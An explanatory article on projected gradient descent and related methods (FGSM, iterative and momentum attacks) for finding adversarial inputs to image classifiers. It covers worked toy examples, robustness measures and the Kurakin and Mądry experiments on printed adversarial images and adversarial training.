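# Projected gradient descent as a search for adversarial inputs, and what it can say about a network's instability

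## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to its input?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for inputs on which a neural network fails. It starts from an input that the network handles correctly, such as a photograph with the right label, and looks for a small change that produces a wrong answer. Researchers use it to test networks against deliberate tampering and to generate difficult examples for training. Some also treat its results as a measure of how unstable a network is around an input. Interpreting the results this way requires care because people use "unstable" for at least four different properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

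### Scores, loss and derivatives

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. The input x is a list of numbers (784 pixel intensities for a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit), and the network turns it into one score, or logit, per class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

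The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input number, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest.

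The Jacobian J contains more information than the input gradient because it has a separate row for each score. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which score i changes when input number j changes. A small change δ to the input therefore changes the scores by about Jδ. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that, for networks made of piecewise linear units, the formula is exact as long as the change does not switch any unit on or off.

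A toy network with two input numbers and two classes is enough to see what J contains. Suppose that at some input x the scores are 2 and 1, that class 1 is correct, and that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the second input number by 0.1 leaves the score of class 1 unchanged and raises the score of class 2 by 0.5. The largest singular value of J is the greatest factor by which J can stretch any small change, including one that mixes the two inputs, and its singular direction is the change that J stretches by that factor. Here the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.7, for raising both inputs equally, and √5 ≈ 2.2, for moving them equally in opposite directions. A change of length 0.1 moves the scores by 0.67 in the first direction and by 0.22 in the second.

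The network's answer, though, depends only on the gap between the two scores. That gap is 1 at x, and a change (δ₁, δ₂) reduces it by δ₁ + 5δ₂. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about (0.27, 1.34), which lies along (1, 5), while the most stretched direction lies along (1, 1). So even in a network this small, the direction that changes the scores most is different from the one that closes the gap fastest.

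### Perturbations and adversarial inputs

A perturbation, written δ, is the change added to an input, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input number. The perturbation (0.2, 0.2) has size 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.2 in ℓ∞. The budget ε is the largest size allowed, and the ε-ball is the set of all inputs within that budget of the original. Neither norm is a good measure of how different two images look to a person. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance although a person would see no difference.

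An adversarial input is an input inside the ε-ball that the network misclassifies even though it classifies the original correctly. Researchers usually score a whole network by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a network labels 95 of 100 images correctly and the attack flips 40 of those, robust accuracy is 55%. This figure has to be reported with the attack used, because a better attack may lower it. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes, a failed attack means only that nobody has found an adversarial input yet.

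Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered this sensitivity in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or separate training data. Depth was not the cause, since a linear classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062, against 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) criticised the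 continued reading of the result as a flaw specific to deep networks.

### Four quantities that go by the name of instability

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) separates several questions that are all called "robustness": whether a failure exists in the ball, how large a ball is free of failures, what the highest loss in the ball is, and what proportion of the ball fails. For practical purposes, answering either the radius question or the proportion question also settles whether a failure exists. Work on Jacobians adds a quantity that Zhao doesn't list, local amplification.

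Suppose an opponent knows the network perfectly and may make any change within the budget. A user who wants to know how badly the network can then do is asking for the largest loss in the ε-ball:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) built its account of robustness around this maximum. In the toy network, if the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2 and the scores stay linear across the whole ball, the worst perturbation raises both inputs by 0.2, which takes the scores to 2.6 and 2.8. The answer flips and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.80. However, loss is an imperfect proxy for failure. With two classes, any loss above 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) means a wrong answer, but with ten classes, the answer can be right or wrong when the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30.

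Someone choosing a camera or a sensor may have no fixed budget in mind and may ask instead how much disturbance an input can take before the answer changes. That is the distance to the nearest failure:

$$\min \{\, \|\delta\| : \text{the network misclassifies } x+\delta \,\}.$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, *DeepFool* (2015) measures the smallest input change that can flip the label as the straight-line distance to the decision boundary, the surface on which the two classes tie. This distance is the score gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient, which for the toy network gives 1/√26 ≈ 0.196 in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the distance is 1/6 ≈ 0.167. For a curved network, the same division only estimates the distance, and *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) calls this estimate the linear robustness radius.

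Averages over many inputs can hide how close each input is to its nearest failure. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) therefore distinguishes adversarial frequency, which is how often an input has a failure within ε, from adversarial severity, which reflects how close those failures are to the input. One network may fail on many inputs but only under perturbations of nearly size ε, while another may fail on few inputs but under much smaller perturbations. Robust accuracy corresponds to adversarial frequency and does not measure severity.

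Amplification concerns very small perturbations and needs neither a budget nor a correct label. For a direction v it is

$$\frac{\|Jv\|}{\|v\|},$$

and the singular values and directions of J describe it completely. It answers the question of which changes the network responds to at all, which matters to an engineer deciding what to measure precisely. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, use the largest singular value and its direction for this purpose. The spread of the values matters too. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) turns it into a rough count of sensitive directions with the participation ratio, the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. The toy network scores 1.6 out of a possible 2.

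One can also bound the amplification for all inputs at once by multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer. Szegedy and his co-authors calculated these limits for the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The product of their eight figures is nearly 800,000, not counting the normalisation layers. They noted that although a small bound rules out adversarial inputs, a large bound does not show that any exist.

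The remaining quantity is the failure probability. A user whose inputs suffer from rain, dust or electrical noise, with no opponent involved, will want to know how often the network goes wrong:

$$P_{\delta \sim D}\,[\, \text{the network misclassifies } x+\delta \,].$$

The failure probability means little unless we specify D, the distribution from which the perturbations come. If D is uniform over the toy network's ε-ball, 2.5% of perturbations cause a failure. If D is Gaussian with the same standard deviation, about 4.5% do, partly because some land outside the ball. Zhao argues that the worst-case questions suit security and that the failure probability suits reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk below some acceptable level. Other measures fall between the two, such as the average over the worst few per cent of perturbations, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025)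 describes the worst case as the extreme point of that range.

### Two networks that agree on the largest loss

The four quantities are related, but none of them determines the others. We can compare the toy network, A, with a network B that also has scores 2 and 1 at x. In B, the score of class 2 stays at 1, and a perturbation of ℓ∞ size s lowers the score of class 1 to 2 − 30s², whatever its direction. The perturbation budget is 0.2 for both networks.

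| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss in the ε-ball | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ℓ∞ distance to the nearest failure | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| Singular values of the Jacobian at x | 6.7 and 2.2 | 0 and 0 |
| Failure probability, uniform over the ball | 2.5% | 16.7% |

An opponent can do equal damage to A and B. B looks perfectly stable if judged by its singular values, because its scores are flat at x and bend downwards only further out. But random perturbations break B more than six times as often as they break A, because A fails in one corner of the ball and B fails all the way round the edge. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) similarly object to treating robustness as a yes-or-no property, because an input then counts as non-robust whether 99% or 1% of its surroundings are correctly classified.

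B is an artificial function, but ordinary training choices can also make these quantities disagree. Panahi and colleagues study two classes of points that form equal, round Gaussian clouds, and compare the ideal classifiers that result from training with squared error and with cross-entropy. The two classifiers have the same decision boundary, so each input is equally far from failure under both, but their amplification differs. The cross-entropy score has the same slope everywhere, while the squared-error score is steepest at the boundary and flattens on either side. When the paper's separation parameter is 1, the slope at an input 4 units from the boundary is 1 for cross-entropy and about 0.035 for squared error. Dividing score by slope gives the correct distance of 4 for the cross-entropy classifier but about 27 for the squared-error classifier, so a user who relied on local derivatives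 would think the squared-error classifier nearly seven times safer than it is.

PGD estimates the top row of the table. It repeatedly moves the input in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss, and returns the input to the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that PGD is not guaranteed to reach the maximum, since a real network's loss can have many peaks, so the loss it attains is a lower bound on the true maximum. If PGD finds a misclassified input, that input proves that a failure exists, and the distance to it is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure. Even a perfect run would return 0.80 for both A and B, and a user could not tell from that number which fails more often in the rain.

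## How does projected gradient descent search for an adversarial input?

Finding the largest loss in the ε-ball means maximizing a function of hundreds or thousands of variables, and for most networks there is no known formula for the maximum. But computing the input gradient at a single point takes little compute. PGD uses this gradient to approximate the loss as a linear function near the current input, takes the best step under that approximation, and then computes the gradient again at the new point.

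### The best step when the loss is linear

Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + g\cdot\delta,$$

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The task is to choose the δ in the ε-ball that makes this sum as large as possible, and the answer depends on the norm.

In ℓ∞, each input number may change by up to ε whatever happens to the others, so we can choose each change separately. The best choice is to raise input number i by the full ε if gᵢ is positive and to lower it by ε if gᵢ is negative:

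$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Only the sign of each derivative affects the step, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 changes as much as a pixel with a derivative of 10.

In ℓ2, all the input numbers share one budget, and it pays to spend more of it where the derivative is large. The sum g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along g:

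$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

For network A of the previous section, where g is about (0.27, 1.34), a budget of 0.2 gives the step (0.2, 0.2) in ℓ∞ and about (0.04, 0.20) in ℓ2, and both steps flip the answer. The linear formula gives a loss of 0.64 after the ℓ∞ step, but the true loss is 0.80 because cross-entropy curves upwards even when the scores are linear. The step direction is still right, since with two classes the loss depends only on the score gap.

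*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used the ℓ∞ result to explain why tiny input changes can have such large effects. If a linear score has n weights with average magnitude m, the sign step moves it by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs although no single input changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.5 and a budget of 0.01, the sign step moves the score by 3.9. Uniform random noise with the same budget raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so if all the weights have equal magnitude, it typically moves the score by only about 0.08.

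### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which the same paper introduced, takes the ℓ∞ step once, at full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

The method takes one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation in the ε-ball does more harm than the one the method finds.

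FGSM assumes that the gradient at x predicts a deep network's loss at a distance of ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks made of piecewise linear units, which divide the input space into regions and behave linearly inside each one. The original input and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial inputs. That may be too strong, because the number of regions doesn't show how much the gradient changes between them. But the crossings are a good reason to measure the gradient again along the way.

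Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, did so with the basic iterative method. It starts at the original input and repeats the sign step with a smaller size α, clipping after each step:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping resets it to the nearest allowed value. Clipping also keeps pixels between 0 and 255. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, derives each step as a small version of the FGSM problem. The step linearises the loss at the current point, then maximises this linear approximation over a small ℓ∞ box around that point.

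PGD generalises this by replacing clipping with projection, which moves a point outside the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. It also usually starts at a random point in the ball. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that a search that starts away from the centre and takes steps of any size needs projection to stay in the ball. The method is called "descent" because optimisation usually aims to make a function smaller, and raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.

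In ℓ∞, projection clips each component of δ to [−ε, ε]. In ℓ2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever δ is longer than ε. An image also has to keep its pixels in range. For ℓ2, Liang et al. (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that one can clip the pixels first and then shrink the perturbation. This always gives an allowed point, though not necessarily the nearest one. For many other measures of distance, including those designed to imitate human perception, there is no known formula for the projection, so ordinary PGD does not apply.

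The whole search looks like this, with K steps per run and R runs:

```
repeat R times:
    δ ← random point in the ε-ball
    repeat K times:
        z ← scores of the network at x + δ         (forward pass)
        if z gives a wrong label: return x + δ
        g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ          (backward pass)
        s ← sign(g) for ℓ∞,  or g / ‖g‖₂ for ℓ2
        δ ← project(δ + α·s)
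    z ← scores of the network at x + δ             (forward pass)
    if z gives a wrong label: return x + δ
return "no adversarial input found"
```

With R starts of K steps each, a search that finds no adversarial input takes R(K + 1) forward passes and RK backward passes. The heaviest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on their handwritten-digit network used 100 steps and 20 starts, or 2,000 backward passes per image, while FGSM uses one. To search for the largest loss rather than any misclassification, you can remove the early returns and keep the point with the highest loss.

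### A search in two variables

A made-up loss with two variables is enough to show FGSM failing, PGD succeeding, and PGD failing from a different start. Let the perturbation be (a, b), let the budget be 1 in ℓ∞, and let the loss be

$$L = a - 3ab + 0.5b, \qquad |a|\le 1,\ |b|\le 1.$$

The network fails when L exceeds 3. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can be negative. The input gradient is (1 − 3b, 0.5 − 3a), which equals (1, 0.5) at the original input, (0, 0).

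Both derivatives are positive there, so FGSM raises both variables by 1 and lands on (1, 1). The linear formula predicts a loss of 1.5 there, but the real loss is −1.5, which is lower than the loss at the starting point. The term −3ab causes the error, because it contributes nothing to the gradient at (0, 0) but lowers the loss by 3 at (1, 1).

The iterative search uses α = 0.25. For a fair comparison with FGSM, the first run also starts at the original input, which makes that run the basic iterative method.

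| Step | Point (a, b) | Loss | Input gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.1875 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.1875 | (1.75, −1.75) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 2.25 | (2.5, −2.5) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.875 | (3.25, −2.5) |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 3.5 | (4, −2.5) |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM, but at (0.25, 0.25) the derivative for b has become negative, so the search starts lowering b while still raising a. From the fifth step on, each update pushes a past 1 and the projection returns it to 1. At the sixth step the loss is 3.5 and the network fails. Further steps change nothing, because the gradient at that corner points out of the ball.

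Suppose instead that the random start is (−0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.5. The gradient there is (−0.5, 2), so the search lowers a and raises b. It passes through (−0.75, 0.75), with a loss of 1.3125, and reaches (−1, 1), with a loss of 2.5. The gradient at that corner is (−2, 3.5), which again points out of the ball, so the search stays there for its remaining steps. It ends without finding an adversarial input, although one exists at the opposite corner.

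With only two variables, we can check the answer by hand. The loss is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed, so its maximum must lie at a corner, and the four corners give −1.5, 3.5, 2.5 and −4.5. Nobody can do this for a photograph and a deep network, so a user who sees the second run can't tell from that run alone whether the network has no failures in the ball or the search missed them. The first run does prove that a failure exists, because it ends at an input that anyone can feed to the network to see the wrong answer.

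An adversarial input found by the search needs to be tested again after its pixel values are rounded, because the search treats pixels as real numbers, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that rounding slightly weakens an attack, and that this matters most when the perturbations are very small. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the network.

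### Step size, number of steps and restarts

If the step size α is too large, the search can go back and forth between points. In the example, a search with α = 0.25 starts at (0.1, 0.1), where the gradient is (0.7, 0.2), and moves to (0.35, 0.35). The gradient there is (−0.05, −0.55), so the search moves back to (0.1, 0.1). It repeats these two steps indefinitely, and the loss alternates between 0.12 and about 0.16. With α = 0.1, the search from the same start reaches (1, −1) in 13 steps.

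Steps that are too small, or too few, may not take the search far enough. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes one convention, which is to start at the original input and set α = ε/T for a run of T steps. The perturbation then cannot leave the ball, so no clipping is necessary, but the search has no distance to spare for correcting a step in the wrong direction. With T = 4, the run in the table would end at (1, −0.5) with a loss of 2.25, short of a failure, because its first step moved b the wrong way. Increasing T does not help here, because the search always moves b some distance the wrong way first and then runs out of steps before reaching the failing corner.

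Other settings let each pixel travel further in total than the budget. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and ran for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule by trial so that the search could reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. Each pixel can therefore travel 0.4, enough to get from the centre of the ball to the edge but not from one side to the other. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used steps of 2 with a budget of 8, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. They preferred the sign step partly because it makes α easy to choose, since every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly α, however steep the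 loss is.

No single number of steps suits every image. When Liang and colleagues ran a PGD variant with an automatic step size on 88 CIFAR10 images, the number of steps it took to reach its best loss varied from image to image. A run that stops while its loss is still rising has not reached even a local maximum.

The run that ended at (−1, 1) would stay there however many more steps it took, but restarting from a new random point may lead somewhere else. If the steps are very small, every start with b greater than a + 1/6 ends at (−1, 1) and every other start ends at (1, −1). About 42% of random starts therefore miss the failure, and the chance that five independent starts all miss it is about 1.3%. The gradient still helps a great deal, because the inputs that fail fill only about 0.3% of the ball, and testing random points without it would take around 300 tries on average to hit one.

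For a real network, the share of starts that lead to a failure is unknown. Twenty restarts are almost certain to find a failure if that share is one half, but very unlikely to if it is one in a million. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search many times when testing a network but not when training one, because each image is used many times in training, with a new start each time. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack searches for the nearest failure rather than the largest loss, drew starting points from a ball whose radius was the distance to the closest adversarial input found so far.

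### Which wrong answer, and which loss

The search described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted search tries to produce one particular label t. It lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct class, so the sign of the step changes:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{project}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta,\,t))\big).$$

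ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many classes that are nearly the same, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To avoid such minor errors, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

A targeted search can still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether a failure exists. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. Attacking every wrong class takes nine searches when there are ten classes. For 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 target classes instead of running all 999 searches.

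The attacker is also free to climb a different loss from the one used in training. A common alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class:

$$M(x') = \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x').$$

The margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, is positive exactly when the network prefers a wrong class, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner used a targeted form, max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, −κ), which the attacker minimizes to make the network choose class t. Once the logit for t leads every other logit by κ, increasing the lead no longer lowers the loss.

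They chose this formula by comparing seven objectives. On handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes and projection to keep the pixels in range, the perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 4.11 with cross-entropy and 3.41 with the margin between scores. Computing the same margin from the softmax probabilities instead of the scores reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 74%.

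This comparison does not transfer directly to PGD, because Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. It minimises the length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, describe this attack as the main alternative to PGD for ℓ2 attacks, generally slower but with smaller perturbations. Carlini and Wagner blamed cross-entropy's poor performance on how much the length of its gradient varies, which they measured at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial input. No single value of c can balance the two terms over that range. PGD uses only the gradient's signs or direction, so most of this objection does not apply to it.

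With two classes, the choice between cross-entropy and the margin as the loss makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Cross-entropy then equals ln(1 + eᴹ), where M is the margin, and it increases with M, so the two gradients point the same way. With more classes, the gradients can point in different directions, because the gradient of cross-entropy weights all the wrong classes by their probabilities, while that of the margin includes only the leading one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both losses on their CIFAR10 network, and its accuracy was nearly the same, 45.8% with cross-entropy and 46.8% with the margin.

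Cross-entropy can stop PGD entirely when the correct class has a very large lead. If it leads by 110, the probability of the other class is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the search never leaves its starting point. The gradient of the margin does not shrink in this way. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy because of vanishing gradients.

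### Momentum

Each PGD step uses only the current gradient. Dong and colleagues added a running total of earlier ones:

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{k+1}).$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and μ = 0 gives the iterative sign method. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps a single point with a large gradient from dominating the total. "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" argues that FGSM relies too heavily on the linear approximation, while the plain iterative method follows each new gradient so greedily that it settles in poor local maxima particular to one network.

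Their results support momentum mainly for attacks on a network whose weights the attacker cannot see. They made adversarial images for one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. On Inception v3 itself, attacks with and without momentum succeeded every time, so the test could not show an improvement. Carlini and Wagner warn that projection can interfere with momentum, because it moves the point without updating the running total.

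In the two-variable example, momentum with μ = 1 stops the search from bouncing between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.35). At the second step, the two normalised gradients add up to about (0.69, −0.69), so a keeps rising while b falls, and the search goes on to the failure at (1, −1). Momentum can't help the search that starts from (−0.5, 0.5). Every gradient along its path has the same signs, so their total does too, and the search still ends at (−1, 1).

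## What did the experiments of Kurakin and Madry show?

In 2016 and 2017, two groups ran these searches on real image classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the inputs they found still fooled a network after being printed and photographed. They then tried to make a network resistant by training it on such inputs. Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably the search gets near the largest loss in the ε-ball, and used the search to train two networks that other researchers attacked for years afterward.

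### Photographs of adversarial images

Earlier attackers gave their altered images to the network as files. A robot or a surveillance camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker can only change what is in front of the lens. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether changes of a few brightness levels per pixel would still fool the network after a camera had photographed the image.

Kurakin and his colleagues attacked Inception v3, a pretrained ImageNet classifier. They first fed 50,000 images directly to the network, without photographing them. Budgets here are in levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. FGSM halved the network's accuracy with a budget of 2, and raising the budget to 32 did little more. At 128, accuracy fell almost to zero, but a person couldn't recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48. The least-likely-class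 method, a targeted search, made the network misclassify most images even with a small budget.

For the camera test, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images in pairs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light. A program then located the codes in the corners of each sheet, straightened the page and cut out the pictures. They tested each combination of attack and perturbation limit on 102 images.

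They summarised the outcome with the destruction rate. Take the images that the network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. The destruction rate d is the share of them whose adversarial version the network gets right once a transformation T, here printing and photographing, has altered it:

$$d = \frac{\#\{\text{clean right, adversarial wrong, } T(\text{adversarial}) \text{ right}\}}{\#\{\text{clean right, adversarial wrong}\}}.$$

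A rate of 0% means that every attack survives being photographed, and 100% means that none does. An attack also counts as surviving if the network gives the photograph a different wrong label, which matters for the least-likely-class method because that method targets one particular label.

The group tested one set of images drawn at random and another preselected because the attack had clearly worked on them. For each preselected image, the network classified the clean version correctly, left the correct class out of its top five guesses for the adversarial version, and gave its top guess a probability of at least 0.8. The table shows the results for a budget of 16. Its last column gives the share of preselected images whose clean versions the network got wrong after they were printed and photographed.

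| Attack | Destruction rate, preselected | Destruction rate, random images | Clean photographs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 60.0% | 40.4% | 6.7% |
| Least-likely-class method | 87.5% | 72.2% | 4.2% |

With about 100 images per setting, chance could move the preselected figures by about 10 percentage points, far less than the gaps between them. The three attacks also rank in the same order at budgets of 2, 4 and 8. At a budget of 2, the least-likely-class attack has no apparent effect once the images are photographed. The network classifies 93.1% of the adversarial photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% of the clean ones.

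So the attacks that worked best on digital images were the least effective once those images were printed and photographed. An attacker who used FGSM with a budget of 16 on randomly chosen images could still expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs.

### How narrow are the failures that iteration finds?

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to "subtle co-adaptations" between pixel values. Iterative methods need these to reach high confidence, and photographing the image disrupts them. On this reading, an iterative search tends to end in a narrow region of failures, where a small move in most directions restores the correct answer. FGSM takes a single long step, so it is more likely to land in a wide region of failures than a narrow one.

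The preselected images give this explanation some support. Selecting for confidence lowered the destruction rate for FGSM from 12.5% to 5.1%, but raised it from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. If a confident wrong answer meant that an input lay deep inside a wide failing region, the rate should have fallen for all three. High confidence at the end of an iterative search is therefore poor evidence that the failing region is wide.

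However, a photograph is an imperfect test of how wide a failing region is, mainly because it can leave the ε-ball. Printing and photographing change colour, sharpness and alignment, and can easily change a pixel's value by more than 16 levels. Nobody measured how far each photograph had moved. A photograph could land outside the failing region even if that region took up much of the ball around the adversarial input.

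The attacks also differ in the strength of the printed pattern. FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full 16 levels, while iterative perturbations are finer and may stop short of that limit. Slight camera blur can erase a faint, fine pattern more easily than a strong one, regardless of the shape of the region where the network fails.

Preselection biases the comparison further. In the random sample, FGSM pushed the correct class out of the top five for only about 41% of the images, while the least-likely-class method did so for 99%. The preselected FGSM images were therefore the easiest to attack. They may also have been fragile in general, since the network misclassified 18.2% of their clean photographs. This problem affects the random sample less, and the gap between FGSM and the least-likely-class method is still about 60 points there.

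The group's tests with artificial transformations separate some of these effects. On 1,000 images, again with a budget of 16, changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative ones. Raising the brightness by 20 levels moves every pixel further than the budget allows, but such a change rarely restores the right answer. The failing regions must therefore be long in some directions and thin in others, so a single "width" describes them badly. A cleaner test of their shape would add random perturbations of known size to the adversarial input, keep the results inside the ball and count how many still fail.

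In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also found that iterative attacks carry over poorly to other networks. They made adversarial images for one copy of Inception v3 and tested them on a second copy, trained from different random initial weights. With a budget of 16, the second copy misclassified 56% of the FGSM images that had fooled the first, 46% of those from the basic iterative method and 13% of those from the least-likely-class method. The three methods rank in the same order as in the camera experiment. This test changes the network and not the images, so the objection about leaving the ball does not apply. The paper's tentative explanation is that iterative methods overfit to the weights of the network under attack.

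### Training on one-step attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* extended adversarial training to ImageNet. Researchers had previously tried it only on small datasets. At each training step, Kurakin's group replaced half of a batch of 32 images with adversarial versions computed for the current weights. A long search for every image would have taken a lot of computation, so they used a single step towards the least likely class. They drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

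Adversarial training worked very well against the kind of attack used in training. With a budget of 16, the normally trained network classified 29.5% of the one-step adversarial images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 73.9%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. Networks trained on images with random noise of similar strength did slightly worse against FGSM than a network with no special training.

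The protection vanished as soon as the attacker took more than one step. The table compares the two networks at a budget of 16.

| Attack | Normal training | Adversarial training, one step |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the basic iterative method at every budget tested. It still had nearly as many adversarial inputs within 16 levels as before, but someone who evaluated it only with one-step attacks would have concluded that it had almost none.

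Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how this happens. A network can lower its training loss either by resisting strong perturbations or by making the one-step attack produce weak ones. The attack produces weak perturbations if the loss bends sharply very close to each training image, because the gradient there no longer indicates where the loss is high further out. This is a case of gradient masking. One-step training does not penalise it, because it never evaluates the loss in the rest of the ball.

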